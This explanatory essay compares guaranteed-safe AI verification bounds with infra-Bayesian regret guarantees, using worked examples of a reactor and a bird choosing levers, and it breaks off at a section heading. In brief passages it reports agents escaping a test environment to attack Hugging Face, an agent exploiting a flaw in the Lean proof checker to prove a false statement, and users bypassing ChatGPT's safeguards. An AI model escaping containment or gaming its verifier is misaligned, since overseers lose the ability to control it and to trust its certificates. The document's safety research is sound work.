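# Guaranteed-safe AI bounds and infra-Bayesian regret guarantees compared

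## Two kinds of mathematical guarantee for AI systems

Guaranteed-safe AI and infra-Bayesian learning theory are two research programmes that try to prove properties of an AI system's behaviour. Most safety work relies on testing, which can find failures but cannot show that none are left. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT. Evaluators spent several months on it, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

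Guaranteed-safe AI aims to show that the chance of a given harm is at most $p$ if the world model holds. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world. Infra-Bayesian theory deals with agents that are still learning, and its typical result is that an agent's average reward will approach or exceed the level that the best true law guarantees. A law is a partial description of the world that limits what can happen after each action. It is true if the real world always stays within those limits.

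Guaranteed-safe AI puts an upper bound on the probability of a bad event, while infra-Bayesian regret guarantees put a lower bound on a long-run average score. Neither bound implies the other. An agent can score well on average and still cause the bad event once, and an agent that never acts may satisfy a safety requirement but earn no reward.

Making either statement precise takes some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and seeing what comes of it.

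### Agents, policies and rewards

Brittany Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) starts with a bird that has three levers. At each time step, the bird steps on a lever (an action) and either seeds come out or nothing happens (an observation). The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. The environment determines the odds of the next observation, given the history and the latest action. With simple levers, the history doesn't affect these odds, but Gelb also considers a lever that always releases seeds unless it was the last one visited, in which case it releases them half the time.

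A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each possible action, after every history. For example, "always step on lever 3" is a policy. The reward is a number that scores each step, such as 1 for seeds and 0 for nothing. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of every possible history. If the bird begins by tossing a fair coin to choose between levers 1 and 2, and lever 1 gives seeds with probability 0.8, then the probability that it starts with "lever 1, seeds" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The policy's expected reward is the average of the total reward over all histories, weighted by their probabilities.

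Guaranteed-safe AI uses the same loop of action and observation but does not need a reward. Instead, it uses a safety specification, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable and with what probability. A procedure called the verifier computes or bounds the degree to which a policy satisfies the specification inside the world model. Its output, called the certificate, is a proof or bound that other people can check.

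### Credal sets and worst-case expectation

A probability distribution gives every possible outcome a chance, with the chances adding up to one. For a fair coin, it is 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. If a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and there is no evidence about where, the natural description of the coin is the whole range of distributions from 0.4 to 0.6. This range is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. It is closed because it includes its end points, and convex because any mixture of two members is also a member. Vanessa Kosoy, the mathematician behind most of the infra-Bayesian ideas, used much the same illustration, with an interval from 0.3 to 0.45, in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for his podcast AXRP. With more than two outcomes, the interval becomes a solid shape in a space of distributions.

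It is tempting to average over the interval, call the chance of heads 0.5 and carry on as before. A credal set is for cases where there are no grounds for the weights that such an average needs, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. What replaces the average is the worst-case expectation. For a credal set $\Psi$ and a payoff $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f],$$

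that is, the lowest expected payoff that any distribution in the set allows. A ticket that pays $1 on heads has a worst-case expectation of 40 cents. A ticket that pays $1 on tails is also worth 40 cents, since tails too may have a chance as low as 0.4. But the two tickets together pay exactly $1 whatever happens, so the pair is worth a dollar and not 80 cents. Someone who chooses by worst-case expectation would refuse either ticket alone at 45 cents and happily buy both for 90.

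Like infra-Bayesianism, guaranteed-safe AI can use worst cases over sets of probability distributions, so this does not distinguish the two programmes. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to return a set of distributions, and they suggest describing human behaviour this way because a model of people that is both readable and accurate may not be achievable.

### Regret

How good is a learning agent? A raw score says little, since some environments are stingier than others. Learning theory therefore measures regret. In its classical form this is the gap between the agent's expected reward and that of the best policy for the environment, the one that an agent with full knowledge would have followed from the start. Over $T$ steps in environment $\theta$, a policy $\pi$ has regret

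$$\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

Suppose the three levers release a seed with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Over 1,000 steps, a bird that knows these probabilities gets 800 seeds on average. A bird that steps on levers at random gets 500 on average, so its expected regret is 300, and it keeps losing an average of 0.3 seeds per step. A third bird tries each lever 20 times and then stays with the one that released the most seeds. It loses an average of 18 seeds during the trial period and a few more afterwards because it sometimes picks the wrong lever. If the trial period grows with the horizon $T$, but more slowly than $T$, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Learning theorists call a set of environments learnable when one algorithm achieves this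 in all of them.

A regret bound is a theorem that caps this gap for every environment in some specified set. The catch is in the set.

### Realizability

No agent can consider every conceivable environment. Its designers must settle on a hypothesis class, the set of environments that the agent will take into account. Classical guarantees then usually assume realizability: the hypothesis class contains an exact description of the real environment. For a Bayesian agent, which spreads probability over its hypotheses and shifts it as observations come in, this means that the truth starts with some probability above zero, however small. Given that much, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins says that the agent's predictions will converge to the right ones for the policy it is following. (It may stay wrong indefinitely about actions that it never takes.)

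Without realizability the theorem does not apply, and the results range from harmless to bad. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), Gelb considers an agent that assumes coin tosses are independent and have a fixed, unknown bias. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, it gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation in the hypothesis class. If the tosses come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the estimate never settles. At the end of each run the agent gives about two-thirds probability to the side that is about to stop coming up, and it keeps favouring that side for roughly the first third of the next run, so the stretches of error grow with the runs.

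Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a bigger hypothesis class is not a feasible remedy for an agent in the physical world. The computational complexity of the world is far beyond that of the agent, they argue, so any class of distributions that included an exact description of physical reality would be intractably large. Self-reference is another problem. The agent is part of the world, so an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent. But the agent has to work with all of its hypotheses at once, as Kosoy put it to Filan, which makes it too big to fit inside any one of them. Modeling other agents raises the same problem. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends.

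A reader of Gelb's post doubted that this matters so much for learning and gave a counterexample. Suppose a hidden function takes a graph and returns either the size of its largest clique (a set of points that are all joined to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (a set of points with no joins between them). Both quantities are hard to compute in general, but a learner can tell which function it is with one query. If it submits a graph in which every point is joined to every other, the clique function returns the number of points and the independent set function returns 1. The learner can therefore identify a hypothesis that it lacks the computing power to evaluate. The respondent granted this but thought it mostly immaterial, because outside contrived cases it is very implausible that anyone could find a hypothesis class that people can write down, that an agent can feasibly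 learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. This is a judgement of plausibility, not an impossibility theorem, but it is hard to resist for an agent that has to act in the open world rather than in a board game or a small simulation.

In infra-Bayesian theory, a hypothesis need not describe the environment completely. Kosoy's example is an infinite string of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others follow no rule that the agent could compute. Any single probability distribution assigns specific probabilities to those other bits, but a credal set can contain every distribution that gets the zeros right, so it captures that pattern without committing to anything about the rest.

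Gelb uses a betting game to show how this can help. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega, a very good predictor, picks which one to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the player may decline. Bob, a Bayesian, treats each bet as a fair coin flip and expects to gain 5 cents a round. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and in every other case Omega can pick one that he gets wrong. His true expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, includes all the ways Omega might choose in her credal set, finds that the worst case of any bet is negative, and declines. Gelb notes that Bob can also avoid the loss, but to do so he must suppose that his bets influence the true answers, which is an odd thing to believe.

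The best policy for an environment can't be known if nobody can describe the environment, so regret also needs a different benchmark. For example, a bird might face a new feeder whose machinery is far too complicated to model. Under one law, lever 1 releases a seed with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other levers are unconstrained. In the worst case, a policy can secure at most 0.4 seeds per step under this law. This is the law's maximin value, and infra-Bayesian regret measures the shortfall from it. If the law is true and belongs to the hypothesis class, a bird with low regret will average about 0.4 or better in the long run, even if the probability for lever 1 varies within its interval. If another true law in the class puts lever 2 at 0.7 or above, the benchmark rises to 0.7. At the other extreme, a law that permits anything is always true but has a maximin value of zero.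 Assuming that the class contains a true law is much weaker than assuming realizability, but the usefulness of the guarantee depends on how informative the true laws in the class are.

### Where the two programmes came from

The name "guaranteed safe AI" dates from a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The paper gave a common framework to several existing agendas, including a 2023 proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for provably safe systems and Dalrymple's own programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The approach takes its techniques from formal verification, the practice of proving that a program or circuit meets its specification, and its attitude from safety engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade,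 and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They argue that their approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate.

Infra-Bayesianism grew out of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which she first described in 2018 and restated in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). It is one part of that agenda, which aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and Kosoy set out the framework in August 2020 in a series of posts beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. By their own account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel fleshed out the proofs and did the writing. They extended imprecise probability, an older field in which credal sets were already standard, to reinforcement learning. The work has been almost entirely theoretical. Aryal,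 Banerjee and colleagues implemented the first proof-of-concept agent, for small decision problems, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

The two camps use different mathematics but have similar views of what a proof can do. Kosoy compares alignment proofs to those in cryptography, which reduce the problem to trusting the assumptions. A provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about the world model, which they value for making explicit the assumptions that any safety strategy needs.

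The disputed claim is that only infra-Bayesian theory offers guarantees of its kind. If that is right, the certificates of guaranteed-safe AI, and every other formal result about AI systems, must fall short of it in some important way.

Judging the claim requires knowing what each guarantee assumes and which failures it rules out.

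## How a verified world model produces a bound on harm

Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed-safe AI both in words and in symbols. The definition in words requires the specification to encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a probability bound. The world model has to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and where possible it should err on the side of covering too much.

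One proposed example of guaranteed-safe AI is a language model that translates C programs into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to do the same thing as the C program and to be free of certain kinds of security hole. The world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and can't do. It doesn't describe the language model, which can remain a black box because the verifier only checks its output.

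The version in symbols starts from a set of actions $A$, a set of world states $S$ and a set of observations $O$. Write $\Pi$ for the set of all policies, $M$ for the set of all world models, $\Delta(X)$ for the probability distributions over $X$, and $\mathcal{P}(X)$ for the subsets of $X$. A world model $m$, a specification $\psi$ and a verifier $V_\psi$ are then functions of these types:

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)), \qquad \psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1], \qquad V_\psi : \Pi \times M \to \mathcal{P}([0,1]).$$

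The world model takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of distributions over the next observation and the next state. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nothing bad happens. The verifier computes or estimates that score and returns a set of numbers, for example an interval that contains the score. A system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's output falls in a permissible range, such as 0.99 to 1.

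The $\mathcal{P}$ in the type of $m$ means that the world model can return a credal set, which a footnote to the definition allows. The score can then be the probability of staying safe under the worst distribution in each set, which is the worst-case expectation of a payoff of 1 for a safe run and 0 otherwise. The definition doesn't require this reading, since $\psi$ can be any function of the policy and the model.

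### Computing the worst case

For a model with finitely many states, the computation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose an AI controls a chemical reactor that is normal, warm or ruptured. A rupture is permanent, and it is the harm that the specification limits. Each step lasts a minute. Whatever the AI does in the normal state, the reactor becomes warm with a probability between 0.02 and 0.10 and otherwise stays normal. If the AI throttles a warm reactor, the engineers can give only these ranges for what happens next:

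| Next state | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Warm | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Ruptured | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Take the policy that always throttles a warm reactor, and assume that the AI can see which state the reactor is in. Let $u_k(s)$ be the highest probability of a rupture within $k$ minutes, starting from state $s$. With no time left, $u_0$ is 1 for the ruptured state and 0 for the others. The verifier then works backwards from the end. The ruptured state keeps the value 1, and for the other two

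$$u_{k+1}(s) = \max_{\mu \in m(s,\pi(s))} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, u_k(s').$$

Each round therefore requires finding the worst distribution in the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such models, describes a quick method for interval probabilities. The method first assigns every next state its lowest probability. For the warm reactor these add up to 0.76, which leaves 0.24 to distribute. It then goes through the next states from most to least dangerous, raising each probability as far as its upper limit and the remaining probability allow. Rupture rises from 0.01 to 0.05, which uses 0.04. The remaining 0.20 raises "warm" from 0.15 to 0.35, and "normal" stays at 0.60. In the normal state, the worst distribution gives 0.10 to warm and 0.90 to normal.

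The rounds then go as follows:

| Minutes left | Highest risk from normal | Highest risk from warm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0675 |
| 3 | 0.01125 | 0.0766 |

The last entry for the normal state, for example, is 0.90 × 0.005 + 0.10 × 0.0675. So a reactor that starts out normal has at most a 1.1% chance of rupturing within three minutes, whichever distributions in the sets are the real ones. If the engineers had picked single values near the middle of their ranges (0.06 for warming up, then 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03), the figure would have been about 0.4%.

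The verifier can also bound harm without knowing the AI's policy. Suppose the AI may keep a warm reactor at full power, and the worst distribution for this action assigns probability 0.20 to rupture, 0.50 to warm and 0.30 to normal. If the verifier takes the maximum over actions as well as distributions, the three-minute bound from the normal state rises to 4.8%. That bound holds for every possible policy, including one designed to rupture the reactor. Adding a gate between the AI and the reactor that blocks full power whenever the reactor is warm brings the bound back down to 1.1% for any AI behind the gate. In the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, no output reaches the world unless the verifier approves it, so they can hope for guarantees about systems whose inner workings nobody understands.

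Attaching a separate set to each state and action can make the bound looser than it needs to be, but never too low. Suppose one worn valve causes both the warming and the ruptures. The recursion can still treat the valve as badly worn in one state and as good as new in another. Suilen and colleagues call this independence of the sets rectangularity, and it lets the verifier solve the problem one state at a time. When the sets depend on each other across states, computing the exact worst case for a policy is NP-hard in general.

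### A certificate that others can check

Verification software can itself give wrong results. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four causes: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors, and faults in third-party libraries. It proposes that the software output a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

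To see what such a certificate looks like, change the policy so that the AI shuts the reactor down as soon as it becomes warm. A shutdown works with a probability of at least 0.95, after which the reactor is off for good, and a failed shutdown causes a rupture. What is the chance that the reactor *ever* ruptures? There is no last minute to work back from, but a certificate needs only one number for each state:

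- ruptured: 1
- off: 0
- warm: 0.06
- normal: 0.06

The checker confirms that, in every state, the expected number after the next step is no higher than the current number. For the warm state, the worst case is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, which is below 0.06. For the normal state, every mixture of normal and warm gives exactly 0.06. Since the expected number never rises and every rupture has the number 1, at most 6% of runs can end in a rupture. The real worst case is 5%. A claim of 4% for the normal state and 5% for the warm one would fail the check, because 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.05 is 0.041, which is above 0.04.

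The numbers can come from any source, even an untrusted AI, because a wrong set would fail the check. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved their checker correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Their certificates are for models with exact probabilities, but the same check covers a credal set with finitely many corners, because the choice of a corner can count as one more action.

Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that an outright proof of safety usually rests on an invariant, a property that every initial state has, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Like the numbers for the reactor, an invariant covers every run of the system, so no run has to be traced individually.

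### Proofs, bounds and estimates

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Ad hoc tests (1), or a standard set of tests that makes systems comparable (2) |
| 3–5 | Randomised tests built from a template (3), or an automated search for inputs that break the system, without (4) or with (5) a view of its internal states |
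| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever (6), and that starts where failures seem likeliest (7) |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much is still uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes a proof that the probability is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

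"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Its example of testing at the lower levels is an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing a test driver to step in, from which it concludes that the vehicle's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This conclusion is only probable because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one.

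The mathematical guarantees at levels 6 and 7 hold only in the limit of running the verifier forever. Level 8 is the first level that gives a usable bound if the verifier stops early. For example, if the verifier has covered situations that make up 99% of the probability in the model and found no failures, the probability of failure in the model is at most 1%.

An asymptotic estimate can badly understate the reactor's risk. Under the policy that throttles a warm reactor and never shuts it down, the recursion's values converge to the probability that the reactor ever ruptures. This probability is 1, because the reactor keeps warming up and every minute in the warm state carries at least a 1% risk. But in the third round, neither value changed by as much as 0.01, so a program that stops when the changes fall below 0.01 would stop there and report a lifetime risk of 1.1%. That figure is a sound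 bound only on the risk over three minutes.

This problem extends beyond toy models. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) points out that methods of this type are in practice stopped when the result can still be arbitrarily far off, and that two existing tools for interval models use unsound stopping rules. The paper's method guarantees a margin of error at any point in the computation for a wide range of models, and it can solve some with a million states in under a minute.

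The definition of guaranteed-safe AI is looser than the accompanying advice. It accepts an asymptotic guarantee, and the formal version allows a verifier that never finishes but keeps improving its estimates. A system with a level 6 verifier could therefore meet the definition without having what Dalrymple and colleagues regard as a strong guarantee. The fair comparison with infra-Bayesian theory uses the upper levels, where a finite computation produces a number that is valid in the model.

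### How far the model can be wrong

Even a level 9 verifier can't produce a good guarantee from a bad world model. World models are rated on a separate scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, there is no world model, and the assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 2, a machine-learned model generates a range of causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to those that scientists have proposed. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, so that anything physics permits is also possible in the model.

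Level 5, like level 0, has no world model, but its specification must hold in every possible world. It is the safest level but also a narrow one. Without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs. That is enough to prove that a program always sorts a list correctly, but most harms come from what the outputs cause.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that engineers can write models at level 4 or 5 by hand where they know or control the environment, as with aircraft controllers. They expect that modelling users, economies or ecosystems will require much more machine learning. A world model that a language model writes as a readable program might reach level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

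None of this makes the model certain, so the guarantee needs an allowance for error. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy satisfies its specification over $n$ steps, and that at each step the model fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, given that it has held so far. The model survives the first step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the first two with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, and all $n$ with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If it survives them all, the proof applies to the real world. So the real system satisfies the specification with a probability of at least

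$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For 1,000 steps, this is about 0.905 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, but only 0.368 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. Even a model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step therefore supports only a very weak guarantee over 1,000 steps.

The formula needs the condition "given that it has held so far", which the paper's footnote omits. The footnote gives only the chance of error per step. If $\varepsilon$ limits only each step's overall chance of error, the errors could all fall in different runs, and the highest probability of no error in $n$ steps that can be guaranteed is $1 - n\varepsilon$. That gives 0.9 in the first case and zero in the second.

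Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a more general result. (Alessandro Abate is also one of the authors of the guaranteed-safe AI paper.) They compare two systems in which each can match every move of the other up to a difference in probability of $\varepsilon$. The probability of any event that depends only on the first $n$ steps then differs between the two by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Take one system to be the world model and the other to be reality. If the verifier has shown that harm has a probability of at most $p$ in the model, the probability in reality is at most

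$$p + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With a certified risk of 1%, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is about 10.5%, nearly all of it from model error. To limit model error's contribution to 0.1 percentage points, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about one in a million.

In general, the bound can't be improved, because a model may treat a failure as impossible when it really has a small chance of happening at every step. The certified risk is then zero however long the system runs, while the real risk approaches 1. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) contains an example with the same cause, in which the method pairs a state that can reach the goal with one that never can.

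With credal sets, the engineers can lower $\varepsilon$ by widening their ranges, because reality is then less likely to fall outside them, but this increases the other term, the worst case inside the ranges. For instance, if they raise the highest rupture probability for a throttled reactor from 0.05 to 0.10, the three-minute bound rises from 1.1% to about 2.2%.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest running a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, the guaranteed probability of avoiding harm over a period of 100 steps is about 0.905. Over ten such periods it is again 0.368, so the pauses help only if someone uses them to find and fix errors in the model.

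The verifier can't supply $\varepsilon$, because $\varepsilon$ is a judgement about how well the model fits the world and has to be based on evidence about the world.

### From the model to the deployed system

The reactor's owners can rely on a certificate only if four conditions hold. The verifier must be sound, or the bound may be wrong even inside the model. The formal definition of safety must be adequate. If toxic gas can leak without a rupture, for example, a bound on ruptures does not cover those leaks. The world model must cover what the real reactor can do, with any remaining error counted in $\varepsilon$. Finally, the owners must run the same system that the verifier checked.

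Kang and Kim also arrive at four conditions, but divide them differently: a sound verifier, a consistent mathematical theory, adequate mathematical definitions, and an adequate "schema", their word for the link between the symbols in the proof and the things in the world. The sound verifier is on both lists, and their adequate definitions include the definition of safety. Their schema combines the last two conditions for the reactor, since a proof can fail to apply either because the model leaves out something in the world or because somebody installed a different system.

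The requirement that the theory be consistent is an addition. It is needed because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that an unsafe system is safe. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some trust is unavoidable. But this seems the least worrying of the conditions, because every proof in the theory relies on the same assumption and logicians have been looking for contradictions in the theory for a century.

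The soundness of the verifier is a more practical concern. Mathematicians and AI companies rely on a proof checker called Lean. In 2026, its developers fixed several flaws in its kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects proofs. AI systems had helped find them. Kang and Kim report that an OpenAI agent used one of the flaws to prove a false statement in two different ways. Such flaws matter especially for guaranteed-safe AI, because an AI that searches for proofs of its own safety is, in effect, also searching for flaws in the checker.

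Kang and Kim illustrate the schema with the incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The testers had treated the environment's package registry as a channel for fetching software, but the real registry could also be made to send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim argue that a proof of safety for the environment as the testers understood it would have been valid, and the agents would have escaped anyway.

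A mismatch can also be much smaller than that. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built neural networks whose behavior depends on the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic. These networks fooled every verifier the researchers tested.

Kang and Kim consider the schema the only one of their conditions that needs fresh attention for each system, since different proofs can share the other three. That seems right for the verifier and the theory, but it is less convincing for the definition of safety, because a definition written for a reactor is no use for a medical adviser or a trading system. Anyone who certifies a new kind of AI system will usually have to work out from scratch what counts as harm and how events in the world might cause it.

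## How infra-Bayesian learning produces a bound on regret

A verifier needs a finished world model before it can certify anything, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent starts with a list of candidate laws and must learn which ones it can rely on while acting and collecting reward. The agent loses some reward as it learns, because it sometimes tries actions that turn out badly. Appel and Kosoy prove an upper limit on that loss for a broad family of problems.

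### Laws, environments and regret

The agent acts for $T$ rounds. It knows from the start the formula that gives each round's reward $r(a,o)$, a number between 0 and 1, from the action $a$ and observation $o$. A round can be a single step, such as a pull of a lever, or a whole episode, such as a game of cards. For an episode, the "action" is the policy the agent follows throughout, and the "observation" is everything that happens during the episode.

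A law $M$ assigns to each action a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. The environment $\theta$ supplies the real distribution, $\theta(h)(a)$, which may depend on the history $h$ as well as on the action. The environment is consistent with the law (in symbols, $\theta \models M$) if

$$\theta(h)(a) \in M(a) \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ and every action } a.$$

In that case $M$ is a true law. Nothing else restricts the environment, so it may change between rounds and react to what the agent has done. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well its movements and the objects it handles. For the people around it, the robot has only a set of possible distributions, and they may act differently tomorrow because of what the robot did today. Another example is a trading system whose rivals study its past trades to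 profit from them. The credal sets stay the same from round to round, so these theorems don't cover traps that outlast a round.

Write $f^M(a)$ for the worst-case expectation of the reward when the agent takes action $a$ under the law $M$. The law's maximin value per round, $V_M$, is the highest $f^M(a)$ that any action offers. The regret of a policy $\pi$ with respect to $M$ is then

$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta\,\models\, M}\left(T\cdot V_M - \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\right).$$

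The maximum runs over every environment consistent with the law, so if the regret over a million rounds is at most 10,000, the agent's expected average reward is at least $V_M - 0.01$ in all of them, including those that react to the agent's past choices.

Several laws can be true at once, and a regret bound that covers the whole hypothesis class applies to each of them. The standard is therefore the highest maximin value among the true laws, and the agent can meet it without ever determining which laws are true.

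### Why the benchmark is the maximin value

When environments can change or act against the learner, learning theorists often use a more demanding benchmark, the best policy in hindsight. This is the fixed policy that would have earned the most against what the environment actually did. In rock-paper-scissors against somebody who always plays rock, that policy is to play paper, which wins every round. The maximin value of the game is only a draw on average, because a player can't guarantee more than that against an arbitrary opponent.

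The trouble with the hindsight benchmark is that an agent often can't get near it. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved this with a game that works like a combination lock. An episode has $H$ steps with two choices at each, and a hidden combination of $H$ bits determines which choices are right. The player gets the high reward only if every choice is right. The states that it passes through on the way are random and give no clue, so it can do little except guess whole combinations. Over $T$ episodes, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least the order of

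$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H T},\; T\}.$$

The average shortfall therefore doesn't start to shrink until the number of episodes is comparable to $2^H$, which is about a billion for a 30-step lock. The best policy in hindsight already includes the combination. The maximin benchmark is much lower, because an opponent in this game could also change the combination in every episode, and then no player could do much better than chance.

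*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) proves that competing with the best fixed policy in hindsight remains intractable even when the learner observes the opponent's actions and the opponent switches among a limited number of simple policies. Bandit problems, where each round is a single choice among options, or "arms", present similar obstacles. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) points out that an agent that makes no assumptions about the rewards can compete with the best policy in a small class. But its regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, and there are impossibility results for infinite classes.

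Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the weaker notion of regret as a tradeoff for dropping strong assumptions about how rewards depend on actions. How much weaker the guarantee is depends on the hypothesis class. If the class includes the law "the opponent always plays rock" and this law is true, the law's maximin value is a win in every round, so an agent with low regret has to learn to play paper.

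### A market of laws

Without chance, an algorithm with low regret would be easy to design. Suppose the agent has 1,000 laws, at least one of which is true, and each law specifies exactly which observations are possible after each action. In every round, the agent picks the law with the highest maximin value among those not yet refuted, and takes the action that secures this value. If the reward is at least that high, the agent has lost nothing relative to any true law, because true laws are never refuted and so can't have a higher value than the one it picked. If the reward is lower, the observation refutes the law. This can happen in at most 999 rounds, because at least one law is true.

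When outcomes are random, one disappointing round is only weak evidence against a law, since a lever that releases a seed at least 80% of the time can still sometimes release nothing. The agent therefore has to track how badly each law fits the evidence. Appel and Kosoy do this with a simulated prediction market that they call the Robust Universal Estimator. One of its several precursors is Garrabrant induction, which uses a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The announcement *new paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory* presents the close connection between the two theories as a sign that the research is on the right path.

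In the market, each law has an account, called a bettor, with a share of the total wealth. The market price is a forecast $\widehat{M}_t$, which gives a single probability distribution over observations for every action. After each round, the algorithm raises or lowers each account according to how the law and the forecast compare with what happened. To measure the disagreement between two distributions, it uses the squared Hellinger distance,

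$$D^2(\mu,\nu) = 1 - \sum_o \sqrt{\mu(o)\,\nu(o)},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no possible outcome in common.

Suppose the forecast gives lever 1 a 0.5 chance of releasing a seed, while one of the laws puts the chance at 0.8 or more. The nearest distribution that the law allows is 0.8, and its squared distance from the forecast is about 0.051. If the bird steps on lever 1 and gets a seed, the algorithm multiplies the law's account by

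$$\sqrt{0.8/0.5} + 0.051 \approx 1.316.$$

If no seed comes out, the factor is $\sqrt{0.2/0.5} + 0.051 \approx 0.684$. If the forecast were correct, the gains and losses would cancel on average. But if the lever releases a seed 80% of the time, the account grows by 19% a round on average.

The algorithm chooses the forecast so that the total wealth stays the same whatever the bird observes. An account can therefore gain only what others lose, and it can never hold more than the total. If the forecast stayed at 0.5, an account that began with one two-thousandth of the wealth would typically exceed that total after about 53 visits to the lever. This is impossible, so the forecast has to move towards the law's credal set. The same argument applies to every true law, and it limits the total amount by which the forecasts can differ from each one.

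Agreeing with a true law is not enough, though, because a forecast can do so and still be too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an arm that returns a reward of 0.8, a true law that guarantees at least 0.7, and a forecast that stays at 0.9. The forecast is inside the law's credal set, so the law's account never gains from the error. For this reason the market includes a pessimistic bettor, whose account the algorithm multiplies after each round by

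$$1 + \eta\,(\text{forecast reward} - \text{actual reward}).$$

The stake $\eta$ is $\sqrt{\ln 2 / T}$, or about 0.0008 for a million rounds. If the forecasts are too high for long enough, even this small stake makes the account grow, which pushes the forecasts down. Another account, tied to the uniform distribution, only prevents division by zero.

### Earning reward and testing laws

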